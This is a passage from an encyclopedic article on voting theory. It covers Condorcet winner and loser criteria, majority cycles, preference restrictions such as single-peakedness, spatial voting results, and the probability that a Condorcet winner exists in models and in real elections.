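McCune and Wilson calculated how often such winners occur in three-candidate elections under two standard probability models. Under impartial culture, each voter picks one of the six rankings at random. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. They also simulated 100,000 elections for each of several spatial models, in which 4,001 voters and three candidates have positions on one or two issues and voters prefer closer candidates. In these models, the least popular candidate can also be the one with the greatest total distance from the voters. McCune and Wilson then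 examined real ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States.

The table gives the share of elections in which the instant-runoff winner was the weakest candidate by each measure, when every ballot ranks all three candidates:

| Model or data | Borda loser | Most last places | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.81% | 7.18% | – |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.78% | 6.38% | – |
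| One issue, most voters near the centre | 1.74% | 0% | 0.19% |
| One issue, two equal camps | 8.86% | 0% | 0.69% |
| One issue, camps of 60% and 40% | 1.68% | 0% | 3.68% |
| Two issues, most voters near the centre | 0.33% | 1.27% | 0.11% |
| Two issues, equal camps on both | 12.08% | 8.53% | 2.70% |
| Australia, 325 elections | 0.31% | 5.85% | – |
| Scotland, 1,128 elections | 1.42% | 3.37% | – |
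| United States, 401 elections | 0.25% | 2.74% | – |

The zeros follow from the runoff argument. If voters rank three candidates by distance along a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. Every voter ranks one of the other two last, so the one ranked last more often is a majority loser and cannot win.

The Borda loser wins most often when the electorate is polarised. In a typical case, a and c share the voters on one side, while b is the only candidate on the other. The more central candidate, c, is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first places. After c is eliminated, a narrowly beats b with c's votes. But a has the lowest Borda score because b has so many first places.

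Many real voters rank only one candidate, so McCune and Wilson also ran simulations in which each voter had a 35% chance of doing this. With equal camps on both issues, the most distant candidate won 21.2% of these simulated elections. The Borda loser, calculated by giving each unranked candidate half a point, won 0.3% of the time, down from 12.08%. The measure used can therefore matter more than the voting rule.

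The figures for real elections are also partly estimates. Most of these elections had more than three candidates, so McCune and Wilson eliminated candidates by the instant-runoff method until three remained, then filled in missing rankings in proportion to those of similar voters. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, and the table uses a version with one candidate per party. On the original ballots, with half a point for each unranked candidate, the Borda loser won four of the Scottish elections and none of the others.

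A 2021 city council election in Minneapolis shows how unclear it can be which candidate is weakest. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 to 4,037 in the last round, after Cam Gordon was eliminated. Worlobah has the lowest Borda score if unranked candidates get no points, Gordon does if they get half a point, and Arab does if they get a full point. There was no Condorcet loser, because head-to-head, Worlobah defeated Arab, Arab defeated Gordon, and Gordon defeated Worlobah.

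### Neither criterion implies the other

The Borda count and instant-runoff voting satisfy the loser criterion but not the winner criterion. Minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, satisfies the winner criterion but not the loser criterion. It can elect a Condorcet loser if all the loser's defeats are narrow.

Suppose there are nine voters. Three rank the alternatives a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. Now add a fourth alternative, d, which four of the nine put first and the other five put last.

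| | over a | over b | over c | over d | Margin of worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| b | 3 | – | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| c | 6 | 3 | – | 5 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 1 |

Every rival defeats d by 5 to 4, so d is the Condorcet loser. Five of the nine voters rank d last, so it is also a majority loser. But a, b and c each lose to another candidate by 6 to 3, so minimax elects d.

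Sasaki notes in *The Weighted Margin Rules and Condorcetian Criteria* that a Condorcet loser cannot win in this way when there are only three alternatives. If x loses to both y and z, either one of them defeats the other and is the Condorcet winner, or they tie and neither has any defeats. In both cases x does not win. With four or more alternatives, the loser's rivals can form a cycle in which each has a large defeat.

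Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, reports that Felsenthal rejects minimax because it can elect Condorcet losers and majority losers, which many writers find "especially intolerable". Darlington defends the rule with a similar example, in which he places 11 voters and the candidates in a space with three issues. The Condorcet loser's average distance from the voters is 42 units, while each rival's is between 78 and 82. He concludes that the loser is the best candidate and that the criterion is wrong.

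But the same ballots also fit an arrangement in which the Condorcet loser is much farther from the voters, on average, than any rival. The three rivals are close together and the loser is far away. Its six opponents are beside the rivals, and its five supporters are just past the halfway point from the rivals to the loser. Small shifts in position can then reproduce every ranking. Darlington's example shows that a Condorcet loser can be the best candidate, but we can't tell from the ballots whether it is.

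He has a better argument based on how close each candidate is to being a Condorcet winner. In the nine-voter profile, d would defeat everyone if one of the five voters who rank it last moved it to first place. Each of the others would need two voters to change their ballots. In a 605-voter example of Darlington's, the Condorcet loser needs one changed ballot and every rival needs more than 100. But this shows only that d is the closest to being a Condorcet winner, and a majority still prefers any of the other three to d.

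Several rules satisfy both criteria. Under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet loser scores lowest because it has only defeats, while every other candidate has at least one win. Nanson's rule eliminates it in the first round because its Borda score is below average. It can't be first in a Kemeny ranking, since swapping it with the next candidate would reduce the ranking's disagreements with the voters. Approval voting satisfies neither criterion. In the three-voter example where everyone ranks d third, d wins if each voter approves three candidates.

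| | Satisfies the loser criterion | Violates the loser criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the winner criterion | Black, Copeland, Kemeny, Nanson, ranked pairs | Minimax |
| Violates the winner criterion | Borda count, instant-runoff voting | Plurality, approval voting |

Holliday proved that no rule can satisfy the Condorcet winner criterion, the Condorcet loser criterion, positive involvement and resolvability together. Positive involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks a winner first never makes that winner lose. Resolvability requires that when several candidates tie for first place, adding one voter can make any of them the sole winner. Of these four conditions, the Borda count violates only the Condorcet winner criterion, minimax only the Condorcet loser criterion, and ranked pairs only positive involvement.

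## Why a Condorcet winner can fail to exist

The smallest majority cycle needs only three voters. One has the ranking a, b, c, another has b, c, a, and the last has c, a, b.

| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | – | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | – |

Suppose a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a, each by two votes to one. Every alternative loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. Condorcet found that majorities can form such a cycle, which theorists now call the Condorcet paradox.

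The majority preferences form a cycle, even though none of the three voters has cyclic preferences, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. Only voter 1 belongs to both majorities and so must prefer a to c. The other two voters prefer c to a and outvote voter 1. Any two majorities share at least one voter, but the voters they share may be a small minority. As Miller points out, no voter can belong to every majority in a cycle, because that voter's own preferences would then be cyclic.

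A voter can agree with at most two of the three defeats in a three-way cycle, so the majorities average at most two-thirds of the voters, and at least one of them is no larger than that. For a cycle of k alternatives, the average is at most (k − 1)/k.

### Ties and cycles

If a fourth voter with the ranking a, b, c joins the three, a still defeats b and b still defeats c, but a and c now tie. There is still no Condorcet winner, although a is a weak Condorcet winner. A fifth voter with the same ranking breaks the tie and makes a the Condorcet winner. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses the four-voter profile to show that removing a voter can leave a profile without a weak Condorcet winner.

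Only ties and cycles can prevent a Condorcet winner from existing. If a profile has no Condorcet winner, either some weak winner ties with a rival, or every alternative loses to at least one other. In the second case, there must be a cycle. From any alternative, we can move to one that defeats it, then to one that defeats that one, and so on. Since there are finitely many alternatives, this path eventually returns to one it has already visited. With an odd number of voters and no equal rankings, ties cannot occur, so only a cycle can prevent a Condorcet winner.

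A cycle among lower alternatives does not prevent a Condorcet winner from existing. In the earlier example where all three voters rank d second, d is the Condorcet winner even though a, b and c form a cycle. That example has no Condorcet loser, because a, b and c each defeat one of the others. In the example where all three voters rank d third, d is the Condorcet loser, and there is no Condorcet winner because the others form a cycle.

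Without ties, there must be at least four alternatives for a Condorcet winner to exist without a Condorcet loser, or a loser without a winner. If there are only three and one defeats both of the others, whichever of those two loses to the other is the Condorcet loser.

### McGarvey's theorem

Longer and more complicated cycles are possible too. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of defeats and ties. For each pair of alternatives, we can draw an arrow in either direction, or no arrow for a tie, and some profile will have exactly that majority graph.

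The proof uses two voters for each arrow. For an arrow from x to y, one voter ranks x first, y second and the remaining alternatives below them in any order. The other voter ranks those remaining alternatives first, in the reverse order, and then x and y. Both voters prefer x to y but disagree about every other pair, so together they give x a margin of 2 over y and change no other margin. Doing this for every arrow gives the required profile.

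For the cycle of a, b and c, the voters are:

| Arrow | One voter | The other voter |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| b to c | b, c, a | a, b, c |
| c to a | c, a, b | b, c, a |

Each of the three rankings in the original example appears twice. Repeating the two voters for an arrow increases its margin, so the same method can produce any even margins.

With m alternatives and no ties, the construction uses m(m − 1) voters, or 90 for ten alternatives, but far fewer are enough. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, credit Stearns (1959) with reducing the number to m + 2, and Erdős and Moser (1964) with reducing it to a constant times m/log m. No method can improve on that rate of growth. There are 2^(m(m − 1)/2) patterns without ties but only (m!)^k profiles of k voters, so a fixed number of voters cannot produce every pattern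 once m is large.

Two voters can never produce a cycle, because one alternative defeats another only if both voters prefer it, and each voter's preferences are transitive. Three voters can produce every pattern of pairwise defeats without ties on up to seven alternatives, but not every one on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) proved in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that five voters can produce every such pattern on up to 12 alternatives, but not every one on 22.

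McGarvey's theorem shows that a Condorcet winner can fail to exist, but not how often this happens. *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) proves that, under impartial culture with an odd number of voters (at least three), each additional alternative makes a Condorcet winner less likely. To guarantee a Condorcet winner, we need to make assumptions about the voters' rankings.

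### Single-peaked preferences

The best-known assumption is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black published in 1948. If a parliament is choosing a tax rate, a member whose favourite rate is 20% would probably prefer 40% to 70%, since 40% is closer to 20%. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a line, called an axis, so that every voter likes them less and less as we move away from that voter's favourite in either direction. Equivalently, for any three alternatives, no voter ranks the one in the middle on the axis last.

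Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters n is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. When the voters are ordered by their favourites along the axis, the median voter is number (n + 1)/2. Let c be this voter's favourite and x any rival. If x is to the left of c, the median voter and everyone further right prefer c to x, because c is either their favourite or lies between x and their favourite. These (n + 1)/2 voters are a majority. If x is to the right of c, the median voter and everyone further left form a majority for c for the same reason.

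With an even number of voters, the two middle voters' favourites and everything between them may tie. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the axis a, b, c, d, e and six voters, whose favourites are a, a, b, d, d and e. The middle two are b and d, so b, c and d are all weak winners, even though c is nobody's favourite.

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles at every level, not just at the top. Suppose a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a, with b in the middle of the axis. Some voter belongs to both the majority for c over a and the majority for a over b. That voter ranks the alternatives c, a, b, which is impossible because single-peaked preferences never put the middle of three alternatives last. The same argument works whichever alternative is in the middle.

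Voters must all agree on the axis, even if they disagree about which alternative is best. This is plausible for amounts of money, though someone who wants either a fully equipped firehouse or none at all might rank a half-funded one last. The assumption is stronger for candidates, because voters also care about things like honesty and experience. With ten alternatives, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings fit any given axis.

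The ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election were close to single-peaked. If we put Begich between Palin and Peltola, single-peaked preferences require that nobody rank Begich last. Of the 132,273 voters who gave a second choice, 8,297 (about 6%) ranked him last. Another 56,309 voters named only one candidate, so we can't tell whether their preferences fit. Begich was the median of all the first choices and also the Condorcet winner.

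The assumption that a single axis fits every voter failed in the 2021 Minneapolis council election, where Worlobah, Arab and Gordon formed a cycle and there was no Condorcet winner. In a three-way cycle, each candidate is ranked last of the three on some ballots, but voters who fit an axis never rank the middle candidate last.

### Value restriction

Single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to rule out cycles. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition in 1966. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, or one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked profiles satisfy this because nobody ranks the middle alternative last.

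Suppose a town is choosing among two bridge designs, a and b, and no bridge, c. Some residents prefer either design to no bridge, and the rest prefer no bridge to either.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Nobody ranks c second, so the profile is value-restricted. It is not single-peaked, because each alternative is last on at least one ballot, so none can be in the middle of an axis. Alternative a still defeats b and c by three votes to two each, so it is the Condorcet winner.

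If the number of voters is odd, value restriction guarantees a transitive majority relation, and therefore a Condorcet winner. To see why, suppose that a defeats b, b defeats c and c defeats a. The majorities for a over b and b over c share at least one voter, who must have the ranking a, b, c. Likewise, the other two pairs of majorities share voters with the rankings b, c, a and c, a, b. Among these three voters, each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, so the profile is not value-restricted.

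Conversely, suppose voters can choose freely from a fixed list of rankings. If the majority relation is transitive for every profile with a given odd number of voters, at least three, then the list must satisfy value restriction. Otherwise, the list contains three rankings like those in the original cycle. With 2s + 3 voters, we can then produce another cycle by giving s + 1 voters the ranking a, b, c, another s + 1 the ranking b, c, a, and the last voter the ranking c, a, b.

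But a profile can have a Condorcet winner without being value-restricted. In the five-voter profile at the start, three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, one ranks them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. These are all three rankings from the cycle, but a is still the Condorcet winner because three of the five voters share the ranking that puts it first.

This matters for real elections, because in a large electorate almost every ranking is likely to have a few supporters. In Alaska, at least 3,652 voters chose each of the six possible rankings, so the profile was far from strictly value-restricted. It still had a Condorcet winner because some rankings were much more common than others.

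### Single-crossing preferences

Another approach is to put the voters in a line instead of the alternatives. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can line up so that, for every pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. The dividing point can be different for each pair.

For example, consider three voters in this order:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
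|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, b, a |

Down the table, the preference between a and b changes once, after voter 2. The preferences between a and c and between b and c each change once, after voter 1. So the profile is single-crossing, but it is not single-peaked, because each alternative is last on one ballot.

With an odd number of voters, the median voter's whole ranking is the majority ranking. If the median voter prefers x to y, everyone on at least one side of that voter must agree, and those voters plus the median voter form a majority. In the example, the majority ranking is voter 2's ranking, c, a, b. With an even number, x defeats y only if both middle voters prefer x to y, so each middle voter's favourite is a weak winner.

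Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee that any voter holds the majority ranking. If three voters rank the candidates abcd, bcda and cbad, their preferences are single-peaked on the axis abcd, but the majority ranking is bcad, which none of them holds. This example also shows that single-peaked preferences need not be single-crossing.

The usual argument for single-crossing preferences comes from economic models of income tax. If one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, we might expect everyone with a lower income to agree, since they pay less and gain more from redistribution. This assumes that income predicts each voter's preference between any two rates. But people may care about fairness or expect to be richer in future, so income alone may not predict their preferences.

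All three conditions allow only a small share of the possible rankings. Elkind and colleagues give the largest number of different rankings that a profile can contain under each one:

| Alternatives | All rankings | Value-restricted | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |

Even so, the conditions can be useful approximations. The 94% of Alaska's two-choice ballots that are single-peaked are also single-crossing. We can line them up from those that rank Palin first and Peltola last to those that rank Peltola first and Palin last. The ballots in the middle rank Begich first, Peltola second, and Palin third, which matches the pairwise results for the whole electorate.

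### Decisions about more than one issue

Once a decision involves two separate issues, there may be no natural axis. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a library and a pool. Miller gives a profile that fits this situation:

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Library only | Pool only | Neither |
| 2 | Library only | Neither | Both | Pool only |
| 3 | Pool only | Neither | Both | Library only |

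Two of the three voters want a library, and two want a pool. If the town votes on each project separately, it builds both. But voters 2 and 3 would rather have neither than both, because each cares most about stopping the project they dislike. Building both defeats building only the library, building only the library defeats building only the pool, building only the pool defeats building neither, and building neither defeats building both.

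In the standard model with two issues, each policy is a point on a plane, whose coordinates might be the amounts to spend on schools and on roads. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a model rarely has a stable outcome. If the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, a policy x in the interior of the permitted region is a Condorcet winner exactly when it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through x, on opposite sides of it.

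This is enough for x to beat any other policy. At least one voter in each pair prefers x, because moving away from x can't bring both of them closer to their ideal points. Those who prefer x, together with the voter at x, form a majority.

We can see why it is necessary by drawing a line through x. If more than half of the ideal points were on one side, a small step toward that side would defeat x. So with an odd number of voters, every line through x must contain at least one ideal point. There are infinitely many such lines and only finitely many voters, so x itself must be an ideal point. Any line through x that contains no other ideal point must have equal numbers of voters on its two sides, and this must remain true as the line rotates. So whenever the line passes over an ideal point on one side of x, it must pass over another on the opposite side at the same moment.

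For example, suppose five voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The centre, (0, 0), is the Condorcet winner. But if the voter at (0, 1) moves to (0.2, 1), the policy (0.1, −0.01) defeats the centre by three votes to two, and no other policy is a Condorcet winner. We have little reason to expect real voters' opinions to balance as exactly as the original five points do.

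With an even number of voters, a point between opposite pairs of voters can be undefeated without being a Condorcet winner. If we remove the voter at the centre from the original example, (0, 0) ties with (0.1, 0.1), two votes to two. Majority votes can still lead from (0.1, 0.1) to the centre in two steps, because (0.1, 0) defeats (0.1, 0.1) by three votes to one and the centre defeats (0.1, 0) by the same margin. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) proved a general version of this in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*. Suppose the number of voters is even and at least four, no three ideal points are on one line, and exactly one policy is undefeated. If that policy is an interior point and nobody's ideal, a series of majority votes can lead to it from any other policy.

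If no policy is undefeated, a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. Suppose three voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current policy is (0.3, 0.3). The voters at (0, 0) and (1, 0) are as far from this policy as from its mirror image across the line between them, (0.3, −0.3). A point just short of the mirror image is closer to both voters, so they prefer it and it defeats the current policy. Repeating this step with the voters at (0, 0) and (0, 1) leads almost to (−0.3, −0.3), and then repeating it with the voters at (1, 0) and (0, 1) leads almost to (1.3, 1.3).

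After these three votes, all three voters are worse off than at the start. Three more votes lead almost to (2.3, 2.3), and further votes can lead as far away as we like. Whatever policy we choose, every voter would prefer it to a sufficiently distant point. So for any two policies, a series of majority votes can lead from one to the other.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a series of majority votes can connect any two policies, provided that no policy is undefeated. His proof covers any number of voters who prefer policies closer to their own ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters with any continuous utility functions, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally.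 Except under extremely restrictive conditions, a series of majority votes can then connect almost any two policies.

According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), McKelvey's result implies that a single agenda setter, who chooses the order of votes, can almost always get any outcome they want. But the agenda setter would need to know the voters' preferences and be free to propose any policy. The voters would also have to vote sincerely each time, without considering where the votes are leading.

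The evidence from real elections is limited. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sui and others, who looked for two axes that would fit voters' rankings in election data. A ranking fits if the voter prefers A to B whenever A lies between B and the voter's favourite on both axes. The best axes fitted 47% to 65% of the voters. But this is a weak test, since with up to four alternatives we can choose two axes that fit every ranking, including rankings that together form a cycle. Several other studies that Elkind and colleagues cite suggest that cycles are rare in real elections. This doesn't contradict McKelvey, whose theorems allow every point on the plane as a proposal, whereas an election offers only a few candidates.

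## How often a Condorcet winner exists

The simplest way to estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists is to assume impartial culture, in which voters rank the alternatives at random. Real voters don't behave like this, but the model gives exact probabilities that we can compare with records of real elections.

### A formula for random rankings

Let C(m, n) be the probability that a Condorcet winner exists with m alternatives and n voters, where n is odd. Kim and Shin derive a formula for it by producing random rankings in another way. Each voter gives each alternative a random score between 0 and 1, then ranks the alternatives from highest score to lowest. Every ranking is equally likely, so this is still impartial culture.

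Suppose alternative a has scores u₁, u₂, …, uₙ from the n voters. Voter i prefers a to a rival b if b's score is below uᵢ, which has probability uᵢ. From these probabilities we can calculate W(u), the chance that a gets more than half of the votes against b. With three voters,

W(u) = u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃ − 2u₁u₂u₃.

The first three terms count the case where all three voters prefer a three times, so the last term removes it twice.

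Once we fix a's scores, its comparisons with different rivals are independent, because each rival has its own random scores. So a beats all m − 1 rivals with probability W(u)^(m − 1). The average of this over all possible scores is the probability that a is the Condorcet winner. Since there are m alternatives and at most one Condorcet winner,

C(m, n) = m ∫ W(u)^(m − 1) du,

where each of the n scores runs from 0 to 1.

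For three voters and three alternatives, the integral is 17/54, so C(3, 3) = 17/18. A direct count gives the same answer. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle requires the three voters to have the rankings abc, bca and cab, in any order, or acb, cba and bac, in any order. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1 in 18, have no Condorcet winner.

If a beats b, then a probably has high scores, which also help it against c. If the two comparisons were independent, a would win both with probability 1/4, and C(3, 3) would be only 3/4.

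The formula also implies that, with an odd number of voters, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is exactly twice as high with four alternatives as with three. Replacing every score u by 1 − u turns W into 1 − W, so the distribution of W is symmetric around 1/2. Let V = W − 1/2, and let v be the average of V². The averages of V and V³ are zero, so C(3, n) = 3/4 + 3v and C(4, n) = 1/2 + 6v. Therefore 1 − C(4, n) = 2(1 − C(3, n)). With three voters and four alternatives, 1 profile in 9 has no Condorcet winner.

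### Large electorates

With many voters, W(u) depends almost entirely on the average of a's scores, which is approximately normally distributed. The integral over n scores then becomes an integral over a single variable. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, give a version of it that leads to these limits:

| Alternatives | Probability of a Condorcet winner |
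|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% |
| 4 | 82.5% |
| 5 | 74.9% |
| 6 | 68.5% |
| 7 | 63.1% |
| 10 | 51.1% |

For three alternatives, the exact expression 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) follows from a more general formula in Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*.

Caizergues and colleagues also studied how quickly the probability approaches its limit. When the number of voters is odd, the limit is soon a good approximation. When it is even, ties lower the probability by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of voters. With three alternatives, a Condorcet winner exists in 93.1% of profiles with five voters but only 44.4% of those with four. With 100 voters the figure is still only about 80%, compared with 91.3% for 101.

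Under impartial anonymous culture, where every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, cycles are a little rarer. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among three alternatives as 15/16, or 93.75%, in the limit of many voters.

### Kelly's conjectures

In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that, under impartial culture, adding an alternative makes a Condorcet winner less likely, and so does adding two voters. Kim and Shin proved both conjectures for odd numbers of voters, the first with at least three voters and the second with at least three alternatives. With three alternatives, the chance of no Condorcet winner rises from 5.6% with three voters to 6.9% with five and 8.7% with 101.

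The proof that two more voters make a Condorcet winner less likely compares electorates of n and n + 2 voters, where n is odd, with one of n + 1 voters, where ties are possible. Suppose that with n + 1 voters, candidate a beats a given rival with probability w and ties with probability t. If another voter joins, a wins with probability w + tv, where v is the probability that the new voter prefers a to the rival. If a voter leaves instead, a wins with probability w + tq, where q is the probability that this voter preferred the rival, given that there was a tie.

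Both v and q average one half, so the change makes no difference with only two alternatives. With three or more, the formula raises the winning probability to a power of at least two, and the average of that power is higher when the probability varies more. Kim and Shin show that the variation in q has the larger effect, so the smaller electorate is more likely to have a Condorcet winner. The proof relies on the tie in the middle electorate, so it doesn't work when n is even.

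### Many alternatives

If the number of voters is fixed and the number of alternatives, m, grows, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls to zero. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the rate for any odd number of voters, 2k − 1, as approximately a constant times m^(−(k − 1)/k). For three voters the probability is about 2.78/√m, which Robert May had already proved in 1971. If three friends ranked 1,000 holiday homes at random, there would be a Condorcet winner about 9% of the time.

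We can see where the square root comes from by letting xᵢ = 1 − uᵢ, the chance that voter i prefers a given rival to a. When the xᵢ are small, the probability that the rival defeats a is about x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. For a to beat all of its roughly m rivals, this probability must be around 1/m or less, so each xᵢ must typically be around 1/√m or less. The probability that three random scores are all this close to 1 is of order 1/m^(3/2). Multiplying by the m alternatives gives a total of order 1/√m.

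Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning in the Limit*, show that with a fixed number of voters and enough alternatives, there is very likely no Condorcet winner, because every alternative has some rival that all the voters, or all but one, prefer to it. They suggest that this case matters for recommender systems, where the options may far outnumber the people.

Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, shows that the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of candidates m grows, even when the number of voters n grows much faster than m⁴. The probability is at most of order √(log m) · log log m / m, plus an error of order m²/√n.

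### Impartial culture is not the worst case

William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on these probabilities, argued that impartial culture gives a lower bound for the probability of a Condorcet winner. Sauermann disproved this. Suppose each voter is equally likely to pick abc, bca or cab. Three voters then produce a cycle whenever they all pick different rankings, which happens with probability 2/9, compared with 1/18 for a cycle under impartial culture. With 101 voters, there is a Condorcet winner only if more than half of them pick the same ranking, which has a probability below 0.1%.

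Suppose an odd number of voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution, or culture. Sauermann proved that, for any number of alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner is lowest when each voter's ranking is equally likely to be any rotation of one fixed ranking. This culture treats the alternatives symmetrically, but with three alternatives, each voter has a two-thirds chance of preferring a to b, and the same is true separately for b over c and for c over a.

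### Records of real votes

Todd and Volić counted Condorcet winners in public elections and in polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. The American data include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. As a rough comparison, the last column gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists under impartial culture, in the limit of a large electorate, for the average number of alternatives.

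| Data | Number | Have a Condorcet winner | Average alternatives | Average voters | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.63% | 5 | 70,794 | 74.9% |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 98.69% | 7 | 5,125 | 63.1% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 | 68.5% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 9 | 33 | – |

Only two of the American elections and 14 of the Scottish ones had no Condorcet winner. The American cases were the 2021 council election in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. In Oakland, Pecolia Manigo beat Mike Hutchinson by 46 votes, Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557.

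The online polls differ from public elections partly because they are small. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the website, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. So the larger polls have a Condorcet winner about as often as public elections do. They may also differ from the smaller polls in other ways, such as subject or number of options.

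Ties can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner, because Todd and Volić do not count a tie as a win. Ties are common when only a few people vote and almost never happen in an electorate of thousands. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) uses a collection that includes sports results and city rankings as well as political elections. It found a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases and only a weak one in another 8%, so ties account for more than half of the cases without a Condorcet winner. Among the city rankings, 37% had a Condorcet winner and 28% had only a weak one.

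The polls also offer more options, which gives more chances for a tie or a cycle at the top. We can't tell how much each factor contributes, because Todd and Volić's averages for the polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The polls without one may have had fewer voters or more options.

### Evidence from election surveys

Most national elections don't use ranked ballots, so researchers have to reconstruct voters' rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, did this for 253 elections in 59 countries. The surveys asked an average of about 1,730 people per election to rate parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. After converting the ratings into rankings, they found only one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to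 correct for under-represented groups.

They also drew 10,000 random samples from each survey's respondents to see whether chance could have hidden a cycle. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples produced one. A cycle can be unlikely even when the results are close. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, because D66 also beat GroenLinks. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% of respondents held it. A random sample is unlikely to include enough extra people with that ranking.

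These results are more decisive than the earlier evidence. Barbaro and Kurella cite a 2014 review by Van Deemen, which concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled. The review covered 265 elections from 37 studies and found 25 (9.4%) without a Condorcet winner. This share may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a paradox. Many of the older studies also concerned small groups.

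How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on how a study treats ties. Barbaro and Kurella cite a 2025 study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. The study found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of the elections, but at least one weak winner in every one.

### Why impartial culture overstates cycles

Under impartial culture, every pair of alternatives is evenly matched, so chance alone decides which one wins. The typical margin is about √n votes, or 100 votes in an electorate of 10,000. If each voter instead has a 52% chance of preferring a to b, the expected margin is 400 votes, and a is very unlikely to lose. In a large electorate, even a slight preference can therefore outweigh chance if many voters share it. In Alaska's 2022 special election, the smallest of the three pairwise margins was 5,240 votes, while margins under impartial culture would be around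 400.

The Mallows model, which Caizergues and colleagues also studied, adds a shared preference of this kind. It starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more swaps of adjacent candidates it takes to reach them. Suppose the reference ranking is abc and each swap halves the probability. A voter has the ranking abc with probability 8/21 and the opposite ranking, cba, with probability 1/21. With 101 voters, a fails to be the Condorcet winner about 0.03% of the time, and this probability falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

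The shared preference must not be cyclic, as it is in Sauermann's worst case, so it isn't enough to show that real rankings are not uniformly random. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether each party or candidate was equally likely to take each place in the rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 out of 1,429. But this hypothesis would hold for the worst-case culture, which puts every alternative in every place equally often.

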